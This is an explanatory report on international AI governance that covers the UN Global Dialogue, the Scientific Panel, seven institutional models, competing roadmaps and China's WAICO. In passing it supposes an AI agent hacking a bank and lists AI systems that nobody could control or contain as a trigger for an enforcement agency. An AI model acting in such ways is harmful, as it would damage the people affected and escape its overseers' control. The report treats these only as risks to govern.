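# Proposals for the next steps in international AI governance: global platforms, lessons from earlier regimes and common norms

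## What exists already and what the proposals would add

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and organisations that governments, with companies and researchers, use to try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Almost all of it dates from 2019 or later, and very little of it creates legal duties. Governments and researchers disagree about what to build next. Some want a universal forum at the United Nations (UN), some want a treaty with inspections, and others would rather connect existing bodies. China has founded its own organisation, and the United States prefers national control with selective deals.

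### Why one state cannot settle the matter alone

The case for international action starts with how AI spreads. A company can train a model in one country, and people almost anywhere can use it over the internet. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can also copy and alter it. Governments elsewhere can regulate the model's use on their own territory but have little control over how the company built or tested it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that individual countries struggle to constrain AI and that none can avoid its effects.

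Their figures support this less well than their reasoning does. They report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but such counts grow with public attention as well as with harm, and this one doesn't show how many incidents crossed a border. They also cite 11,079 cyberattacks that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, but only 322 of those, about 3%, hit several member states. The stronger argument concerns who can act when something goes wrong. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, two questions about developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The first was whether a developer should pay if one of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked a Barbadian bank. The second was whether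 her government should be able to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados could write both rules into law, but it would have to enforce them against a company whose staff and computers are abroad.

Few countries can build frontier models. According to a UN study cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the rest. This computing power, or compute, depends on advanced chips, and a state that controls a bottleneck in the chip supply chain can use export controls to limit what others build. Access to finished models can also depend on a foreign government.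 After Washington held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, many US partner countries wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. This concentration leaves most states dependent on decisions made elsewhere, but it also means that a deal between the United States and China could cover most frontier development.

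So it does not follow from the cross-border nature of AI that the world needs a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, distinguish five routes:

- regulate at home and let the effects spill over to other countries;
- apply existing international law;
- adapt existing organisations;
- create new organisations on the pattern of old ones;
- invent kinds of organisation that have no precedent.

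They mainly study creating new organisations modelled on old ones, but warn that recent trends push states towards extending the ones they have. The same division appears in politics. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that no country can deal with the technology alone and that the UN is the right body to do it, according to UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026).

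### The tools

A binding agreement is a treaty or similar text that creates legal duties for the states that ratify (formally accept) it. For example, a customs officer who takes an ivory carving from a tourist's suitcase is usually enforcing the convention on trade in endangered species. Soft law covers principles, declarations and codes that states or companies accept without legal duty. One example is the Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food codes, which nobody can enforce directly but which influences what producers put on their labels.

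Technical standards specify how to make, measure or test something. A4 paper fits printers in most of the world because the International Organization for Standardization set its dimensions. A forum is a regular meeting at which governments talk and sometimes agree, like the yearly UN climate conference. An agency, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, is a permanent organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate. That organization's common rules help airliners fly safely between countries.

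These tools overlap, and legal form is a poor guide to strength. Critics of soft law object that a joint statement has little force if nobody has to follow it. But Maas and Villalobos also cite research in which treaties missed their stated purposes, or states met the wording of a duty while evading its purpose, and other studies in which non-binding norms changed what states did. They add that the United States has come to favour non-binding agreements over treaties, which any plan for an AI treaty has to take into account.

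### How the present bodies arose

On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of non-binding principles. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from that text, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI.

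International work on AI governance sped up in 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies launched its Hiroshima AI Process on common rules for advanced AI. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more member countries than the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. In November 2024 the American government convened an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025.

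From 2025 the UN took a central role. In August of that year the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026. The Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Later that month 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

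Incidents involving AI agents moved safety up the diplomatic agenda during 2026. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 of 194 statements that mentioned AI in that autumn's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts leaders instead, and gives 135, compared with three in 2017.

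On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two days later, a divided General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) lists the United States and the European Union among the objectors.

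### Seven models for a new institution

Proposals are commonly sorted into the seven models that Maas and Villalobos found in their review of 49 proposals. Each model has its own function. The review predates most of the UN's AI bodies, so the list can now also be used to check which functions an existing body already performs.

A body for scientific consensus-building, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), would establish what experts know about AI and its risks and leave governments to decide how to respond. One proposal, a Global AI Observatory, would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems. The UN's Scientific Panel now works in this area. Sceptics of the IPCC model argue that almost two decades of joint assessments came before the IPCC, and that climate researchers have rich data, while researchers studying digital technology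 often have only restricted access to data.

A forum for building political consensus and setting norms would give governments a place to agree on a common response and, while a treaty is out of reach, to publish informal norms. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, for example, proposed an International AI Organisation in a neutral host country that would begin with soft law. Plenty of forums already exist. The OECD, the G7, the AI summits and the Global Dialogue all do some of this work.

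The third model is coordination of policy and regulation, in which a body would align national rules and perhaps certify those who follow them. Trager and others have proposed the most detailed scheme. States would keep their own regulators, and an international organisation would certify each jurisdiction whose oversight meets a common standard. Jurisdictions without a certificate would face trade barriers, as would those whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Governments would therefore have a commercial reason to join, and developers' secrets would be less exposed than under international inspection. It is unclear whether the standards could keep up with the technology. The existing network of safety institutes tests models jointly but does not certify countries.

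Bodies that enforce standards or restrictions would go further, since they would aim to prevent the production, spread or careless release of something dangerous. Such a body might license developers, track chips, inspect data centres or enforce a "red line", meaning a ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Outside the European Union, which has binding rules for its own market, no international body has comparable powers over AI. Kaushik and Korda think the IAEA comparison is misleading, and liken indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". Their objection is a stronger argument against a general ban than against inspecting a few very large data centres.

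A body for stabilisation and emergency response would warn of incidents, coordinate the reaction and keep an accident from turning into a conflict. The World Health Organization does something similar when it declares an international health emergency. The channel between the United States and China falls into this category, but it includes no other states. A weakness of this model is that a warning may come too late to contain a dangerous system that is already in use.

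International joint research would pool money, talent and compute, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. Some versions would work only on safety, while others would hold a monopoly. Miotti's proposed consortium, for example, would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and a moratorium would stop everyone else from building systems that use more than a set amount of compute. No international AI initiative since 2019 comes close to that. Even the modest versions have drawbacks, since a joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, and shared access to those models raises the risk of leaks.

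The last model, distribution of benefits and access, would bring the technology to countries that lack it, either freely or on conditions. Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, is an example of the first approach, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is an example of the second. Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the leading state shares AI technology and, in return, states with no hope of catching up give up the race. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a fund for capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. But access that helps a poor country may also spread dangerous capabilities.

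Several bodies already set norms or give scientific advice on AI, but almost none enforce rules, and arrangements for emergency response are only beginning. Enforcement may be missing because it is the function states are least willing to accept, so the gap alone does not show that the next body should be an enforcer. A new forum can be worth having even where others already do similar work, if it adds members who had no voice before. One organisation can also serve two functions, as the IAEA does by inspecting nuclear sites and assisting nuclear programmes.

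### Five questions for every proposal

Labels such as "forum" or "agency" settle little about how a body would work. These questions bring out the differences:

1. Who joins? Wide membership tends to produce slow agreement on the lowest common denominator. A small club moves faster but may leave out a state whose cooperation it needs, which for AI usually means China or the United States. The choice also covers whether a body is multi-stakeholder, that is, open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.
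2. What may it decide? A body may only report facts, or it may recommend, set standards or halt a project. The voting rule matters as much as the mandate, because under consensus any member can block a decision.
3. Whom does it bind? A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they must then pass the duty on to developers through national law. Chowdhury's proposed body for generative AI would instead issue decisions that companies themselves have to obey.
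4. How is compliance known? Members may report on themselves, or outsiders may check, which is verification. For AI, Ho and others suggest a range from self-reporting to the detection and inspection of large data centres.
5. Who pays? Chowdhury would charge the companies that make or use generative AI, with no conditions attached to the money. Ho and others would draw on member states and development programmes for a body that spreads access. For poorer countries the answer decides whether membership means much, since Veale and others find that many AI initiatives invite them to take part without giving them the resources to do so.

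## A universal forum at the United Nations

Supporters of a UN-centred platform often point first to the countries that other forums leave out. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which states had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and a statement by G7 ministers. Seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, while every state in the Western group had joined at least one initiative.

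The fact that seven states joined every initiative means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only G7 members could join. The count of 118 states that joined none is more informative, since joining any one initiative would have removed a state from it. But the Advisory Body left UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's own AI resolutions out of its sample, and nearly every state could take part in those. The count therefore shows exclusion from the limited-membership groups, where much of the work on frontier AI has happened, but not from international discussion altogether.

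### The argument for equal standing

Most of the 118 countries build no frontier models and host little of the hardware. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to UN figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. A country in this position can't threaten to withhold chips, and its market is usually too small for a developer to redesign a product for it. But it has a seat in the General Assembly, where its vote counts as much as that of the United States or China.

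Supporters also argue that a UN forum would be more legitimate than smaller groups. Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards, but they think rules written by small groups would reflect the balance of power among the few states and companies that have the technology. They say only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people who live with the results. The Advisory Body's members argue that it would be unfair for a few developers and their host countries to govern AI, because most people would then bear the consequences of decisions in which they had no say.

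There are also practical reasons for a universal forum. If a safety rule covers only some countries, developers have an incentive to move to the others, and an incident may cross several jurisdictions before anyone notices it. The Advisory Body adds that talks between states that distrust each other can make it easier for them to cooperate in a crisis. These arguments are more convincing for the use of AI, which happens everywhere, than for the training of frontier models, because a deal between two states would cover most of that training.

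Supporters of a UN forum want different things from it. Secretary-General Guterres says the choice is to govern the change together "or let it govern us" (quoted in *Dialogue as Governance*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He wants a shared framework for managing risks within a year, and a global fund. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue make the more modest claim that the UN is a distinctive place to convene. Many developing countries care most about access to computing power and skills, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay want human rights law as the foundation. Support for the Dialogue also doesn't imply support for a larger UN role. The European Union made a statement at the Dialogue's first session, but it was among the objectors when a General Assembly committee voted on the UN's role in AI in November 2026.

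### How seven recommendations became one resolution

Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023. Its 39 members, who served in a personal capacity, came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The dialogue would meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks. Governments could also use it to voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

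The members decided against an international AI agency for the time being. They had found that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They named some developments that could change this:

- AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- systems whose actions nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
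- signs of superintelligence.

Yet they also conceded that if governments wait for such a threat to appear, any response may come too late. They proposed monitoring in the meantime. The panel could commission research on the question, and governments could share information about incidents in the dialogue. This monitoring works only if incidents are reported to the forum, and the tasks that governments later gave it do not include incident reporting.

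In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. In it they agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue. In January 2025 the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which gave the Secretariat something close to the proposed AI office.

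Negotiations on the details began that same month. The draft of 17 July dropped an earlier provision for facilitators to guide consultations on an AI governance resolution, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that follows digital policy. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), instead requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priority areas. The Assembly did not define the phrase. A common understanding is presumably less than a resolution, but it would still be the first text from the Dialogue that governments had agreed on.

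The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution gave the Dialogue up to two days a year, rather than the two meetings the Advisory Body had wanted, to be held alongside existing UN events alternately in Geneva and New York. It excluded military AI and asked the Secretary-General to support the work within existing resources. Each session has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who write a summary of it.

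### The Geneva session

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*). A month later, the President appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs. Eight months of regional, thematic and online consultations followed, along with 1,532 written submissions (United Nations, *FAQ*). More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026) in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also credit the co-chairs with asking participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums.

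The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, next to a large AI fair run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The United Nations counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. (Scholars in EJIL: Talk! give 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states, but the UN's current figures are lower.) If all the delegations came from the UN's 193 members, at most 30 members stayed away, so at least 88 of the 118 countries outside the seven earlier initiatives were in Geneva. This is good evidence that a universal forum reaches countries that those initiatives do not, but attendance doesn't show how much influence these countries had. The United States either did not take part in the Dialogue or took part only marginally.

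The programme had 12 official sessions. Ministers made statements, the UN's Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, and participants then split into four thematic discussions, each with one co-chair from a government and one from another organisation. Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a network for capacity-building, which the Advisory Body had also recommended. He pressed again for the global fund, which still does not exist.

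López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
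- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' own observations. No government negotiated them or signed them.

### Is this the lowest common denominator?

Few governments would object to the four areas of convergence, none of which calls for any specific action. The thematic discussions in Geneva covered opportunities, divides between countries, human rights, and safe and trustworthy AI together with the compatibility of national rules. The first three subjects each have an area of convergence, and compatibility is mentioned in the fuller wording of the fourth, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Safety has no area of its own, and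 risk appears only as something to weigh against opportunity. Yet Finlay (2026), who co-led the safety discussion, argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, two weeks after the summary appeared, that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed. Governments, however, do not seem to have agreed to follow one.

Even the convergence on human rights appears limited. Scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! searched the delegations' statements and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either. These omissions are weak evidence of opposition, especially since Japan is a G7 democracy, but they do suggest that many governments came to Geneva to talk about something else. According to the scholars, the recurring theme was access to AI technology,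 together with the ability to set conditions on it, and they judge this theme the most likely to produce commitments.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. The UN replies that the Dialogue was never a negotiating forum. Small delegations have few of the lawyers and technical staff that formal negotiation requires, so an exchange of views lets them take part on more equal terms. Shared understanding is then supposed to build from one session to the next.

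That is a fair defence of the first session, but not a permanent one, because a forum that never negotiates will not produce a rule. López herself told reporters before Geneva that the aim was tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

Aneja and Gupta have a different criticism, that the debate was too abstract. Speakers deplored the concentration of power in AI and its misuse by governments, but seldom named the companies or governments responsible. Researchers and affected communities had documented most of these harms years before, so discussing them again adds little. Aneja and Gupta also criticise the lack of serious discussion of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The organisers are not at fault for omitting warfare, which was outside the mandate, but the resolution did not exclude surveillance.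 Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need deliberation from well-established harms, and to use those harms as the basis for firm expectations of developers and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

They are also sceptical of the belief that more access to AI is always good for poorer countries, because it obscures who profits when a risky technology spreads. The co-chairs partly addressed this concern. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* highlights their emphasis on moving beyond access, so that countries can shape and govern AI as well as use it. The four areas do not address whether poorer countries should adopt a given system at all.

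### Who gets to speak

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil-society groups welcomed the Dialogue but found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in it, and that other participants had few chances to engage governments directly. They ask for confirmation to speakers that they are on the list, at least two weeks' notice of panel changes, and help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries. They had also asked the co-chairs to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring, but the four areas of convergence contain no such list.

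The organisers included civil society in the main sessions. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups, gave a keynote at the plenary on the second day, published as Chima (2026), *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*. Each thematic discussion had a co-chair from outside government. Under the resolution, however, the consultations on common understandings are between governments, and outside groups may only contribute to them.

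### One more session before a review

The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have about six and a half months to prepare, and their task is harder than their predecessors' was.

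The Dialogue's mandate is ambiguous about whether it continues after the next session, in New York, and critics object that it may not. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue every year and set no end date, and the UN describes it as a recurring annual event. But the Assembly fixed venues for 2026 and 2027 only, and it left open whether to continue the terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. New York is therefore the last chance to show results before governments may decide the Dialogue's future. That could help participants focus, or it could tempt the co-chairs to settle for whatever everyone will agree to.

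The common understandings are due as an input to that review, so work on them can continue after May. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, advises the new co-chairs to build the consultations around the Scientific Panel's findings. This would at least give delegations specific findings to debate.

### Two plans for what comes next

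Camelli and de Mooij wrote the most detailed plan for the Dialogue itself, in January 2026, with funding from Norway. They want it to produce a single negotiated document, a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with six annexes:

1. A common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.
2. A declaration on information integrity, covering labels for synthetic media, the duties of online platforms during elections, and human responsibility for what AI systems communicate.
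3. A framework for access to computing power, data and skills, with regional hubs and a voluntary trust fund. It would include tools that work by text message where connections are poor.
4. Minimum standards for the AI that governments buy and use, which would also bind their private contractors.
5. A mechanism for interoperability, the fit between different countries' rules that lets compliance with one count towards another. It would set a minimum for documentation and offer templates for mutual recognition.
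6. A paper from the Secretary-General with options for coordinating all the existing bodies: a council, a mechanism between UN agencies or an observatory.

The work would take 24 months. In the first six, governments would agree on the outline and endorse the six annexes. A year of thematic meetings would follow. In the last six months, a first draft would become a negotiating text and then a final text for the General Assembly. A small secretariat would run the process. If the 24 months started with the brief, the text would be ready in January 2028, during the Assembly session that reviews the Compact.

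The timetable has already slipped. The Geneva meeting was supposed to secure political agreement on the structure, but it ended with a summary that no government had endorsed. More seriously, Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate, then ask it for a negotiated text. Such a text could come only from the consultations on common understandings, which would have to expand greatly. The testing framework has a similar problem. It relies on the Scientific Panel to define evaluation protocols, but the Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research in non-prescriptive reports. Camelli and de Mooij also do not give enough evidence for their claim that subjects such as climate and migration advanced only once states had merged scattered initiatives into one framework.

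The second plan comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose AI committee set up a programme on safety and governance. Its November 2025 report, by Zeng and colleagues, is the source of the AI incident figures given earlier. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. No American developer of frontier models took part. The writing group consisted entirely of people from the conference's staff and Beijing research institutes.

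The report's final chapter criticises export controls and "small cliques" of states, and ends with the vision of a shared future for humankind, a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy. But the report is not only a government position, since five of its contributors, including Zeng, had sat on the UN's Advisory Body.

Zeng and colleagues first propose modest steps within the present system. UN bodies that deal with AI would coordinate their agendas, using the Global Digital Compact as a common framework. Discussions would move to a higher or lower level depending on the risk: experts would handle routine problems, specialised organisations would handle risks in their own sectors, and ministers or national leaders would meet to discuss risks that might become systemic. The Scientific Panel would support an early-warning system and explain AI to the public in many languages.

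Later the General Assembly would give a mandate to a new platform, built on the UN's digital office, that could set standards and exercise some powers of oversight. International conventions would gradually turn its rules into duties for states. The appendix lists about 25 mechanisms, each beside an existing institution from which it might borrow. Several go well beyond anything in the roadmap from New York:

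- cross-border reporting on the capabilities and misuse risks of the most dangerous models;
- a common scale for rating AI risks, like the one for nuclear accidents;
- emergency protocols under which states could halt a model's deployment, suspend a risky experiment or freeze flows of money;
- coordinated management of chips, computing power and data;
- lighter obligations for poorer countries, as in the climate convention.

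Neither the final chapter nor the appendix specifies who would decide to halt a deployment under the emergency protocols, on what evidence, or what would happen if the developer's government refused. The Advisory Body listed similar functions for a possible future agency but said it was too early to create one. Zeng and colleagues propose much the same arrangement but give no date or threshold for starting work on it.

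Each plan also contains wording that would trouble the other's natural supporters. Camelli and de Mooij want AI to align with democratic values, which China is unlikely to accept in a negotiated text. Zeng and colleagues want coordinated management of chips, which would weaken American export controls. The plans overlap on shared testing tools, mutual recognition of standards, and help for countries without computing power. If the co-chairs are looking for common understandings by 2027, they are most likely to find them in these areas.

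### The five questions

| | The Dialogue now | Camelli and de Mooij | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society in the room | The same, with a small advisory group of governments and other participants | All UN members, with set responsibilities for companies, researchers and the public |
| What may it decide? | Nothing yet; governments are to seek common understandings | The text of a roadmap and six annexes, for the General Assembly | Standards, and later some matters of implementation and oversight |
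| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Mainly governments; the declaration on information would also set "enforceable expectations" for platforms | States that join future conventions |
| How is compliance known? | No check | Disclosure, and independent audits of AI in government | Regular public assessments of states, with reputation as the penalty |
| Who pays? | Existing UN resources and donors | Largely voluntary contributions | Development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks |

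The enforceable expectations are the least settled item in the roadmap. A declaration is soft law, so national parliaments would have to make the expectations enforceable. Camelli and de Mooij do not say what happens in countries whose parliaments do not.

Funding is currently the forum's weakest point. The General Assembly provided no new money and encouraged states, companies and foundations to pay for participants from developing countries to travel. The United Nations lists four contributors so far: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The list includes no AI company and no state with a leading developer. Small countries without computing power have an equal seat at the forum, but their attendance in New York may depend on whether a donor pays for travel.

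## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China and the supporters of a UN forum are responding to the same inequality, but they propose different remedies. The Global Dialogue gives small countries a seat but has almost no money. China presents WAICO as a source of technology and training as well as a seat. WAICO's founders put development first because they regard unequal access to AI as itself a failure of governance, which should be addressed without waiting for governments to agree on safety rules.

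### Why access might come before rules

The founders argue roughly that AI is becoming a main source of economic growth, so countries without computing power and trained people will fall further behind. They also argue that the leading countries write the standards and latecomers have to accept them. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, describes AI governance as slow and fragmented, with developing countries badly under-represented. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping calls WAICO China's response to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the aim as bridging a "digital and intelligent divide".

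Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is independent evidence that governments care about capacity-building and that China did not invent the demand, but it doesn't show that those governments wanted a new organisation to meet it, or one based in Shanghai.

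The claim that unequal access to AI is a governance failure is most convincing where a country lacks the skills to govern AI at all. A regulator that cannot test AI models will struggle to enforce laws about them. The claim is weaker where access only means more use of foreign systems. The UN's Scientific Panel traced the AI divide not just to access but to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, including their infrastructure, talent and public services. By that measure, a course in testing models would probably narrow the divide more than free use of a chatbot.

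### From an initiative to an agreement

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China used the initiative to declare that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and to oppose exclusive groups that hold others back. China also supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan covered infrastructure, open-source software, standards, safety and capacity-building, and it backed the UN's planned panel and dialogue. Xi Jinping took up Li's proposal on 1 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By June 2026 officials in Beijing were saying that preparations were under way, according to Fudan University's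 *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Until the signing, however, no country had formally announced that it would join (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing WAICO for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The fullest official account, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This was a change from 2023, when China supported discussing an institution within the UN framework. By founding its own organisation, China avoided a negotiation with nearly 200 states but gave up the legitimacy that such a negotiation can confer.

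### What the founders have agreed

According to the ministry, WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development healthy, orderly, "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. It also lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. The RCC is a body of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement.

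Neither account describes WAICO's organs, voting rules, budget or conditions for entry into force. The standing committee of China's national legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Its decision, which 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces, is one sentence long and includes neither these details nor the agreement's text.

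China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported three days later. A multilateral treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of ratifications. Without knowing that number, outsiders can't tell how close WAICO is to existing in law. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China would press ahead with getting the organisation running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). WAICO has been "founded" in the sense that it has a signed agreement and a planned headquarters, but it is not yet a working institution.

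On the five questions, the official accounts answer the first best:

| | What the accounts establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | States: 38 founding members, with an invitation to others | Terms of admission, and any role for companies, researchers or civil society |
| What may it decide? | It is to work on standards, interoperability and open-source AI | Its organs, its voting rule, and whether its standards are more than advice |
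| Whom does it bind? | States that ratify, once the agreement is in force | What members must do, and whether any duty reaches developers |
| How is compliance known? | They describe no check | Whether members report on themselves |
| Who pays? | China has pledged training and projects of its own | The budget, members' contributions, and China's share |

In a body with one dominant member, the voting rule matters most. If each state has one vote, 37 governments could outvote China on a technical standard. If decisions need consensus, any member could block them, including China or a small state such as Laos. The unanswered question about funding is nearly as important, because a secretariat that depends on one government for its salaries will find it hard to oppose that government under any voting rule.

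### Who signed

Representatives of 29 countries signed in July. Stan, citing Reuters, lists 28 of them: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. The 29th is presumably China. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These eight bring the total to 37, one fewer than Guo gave in November.

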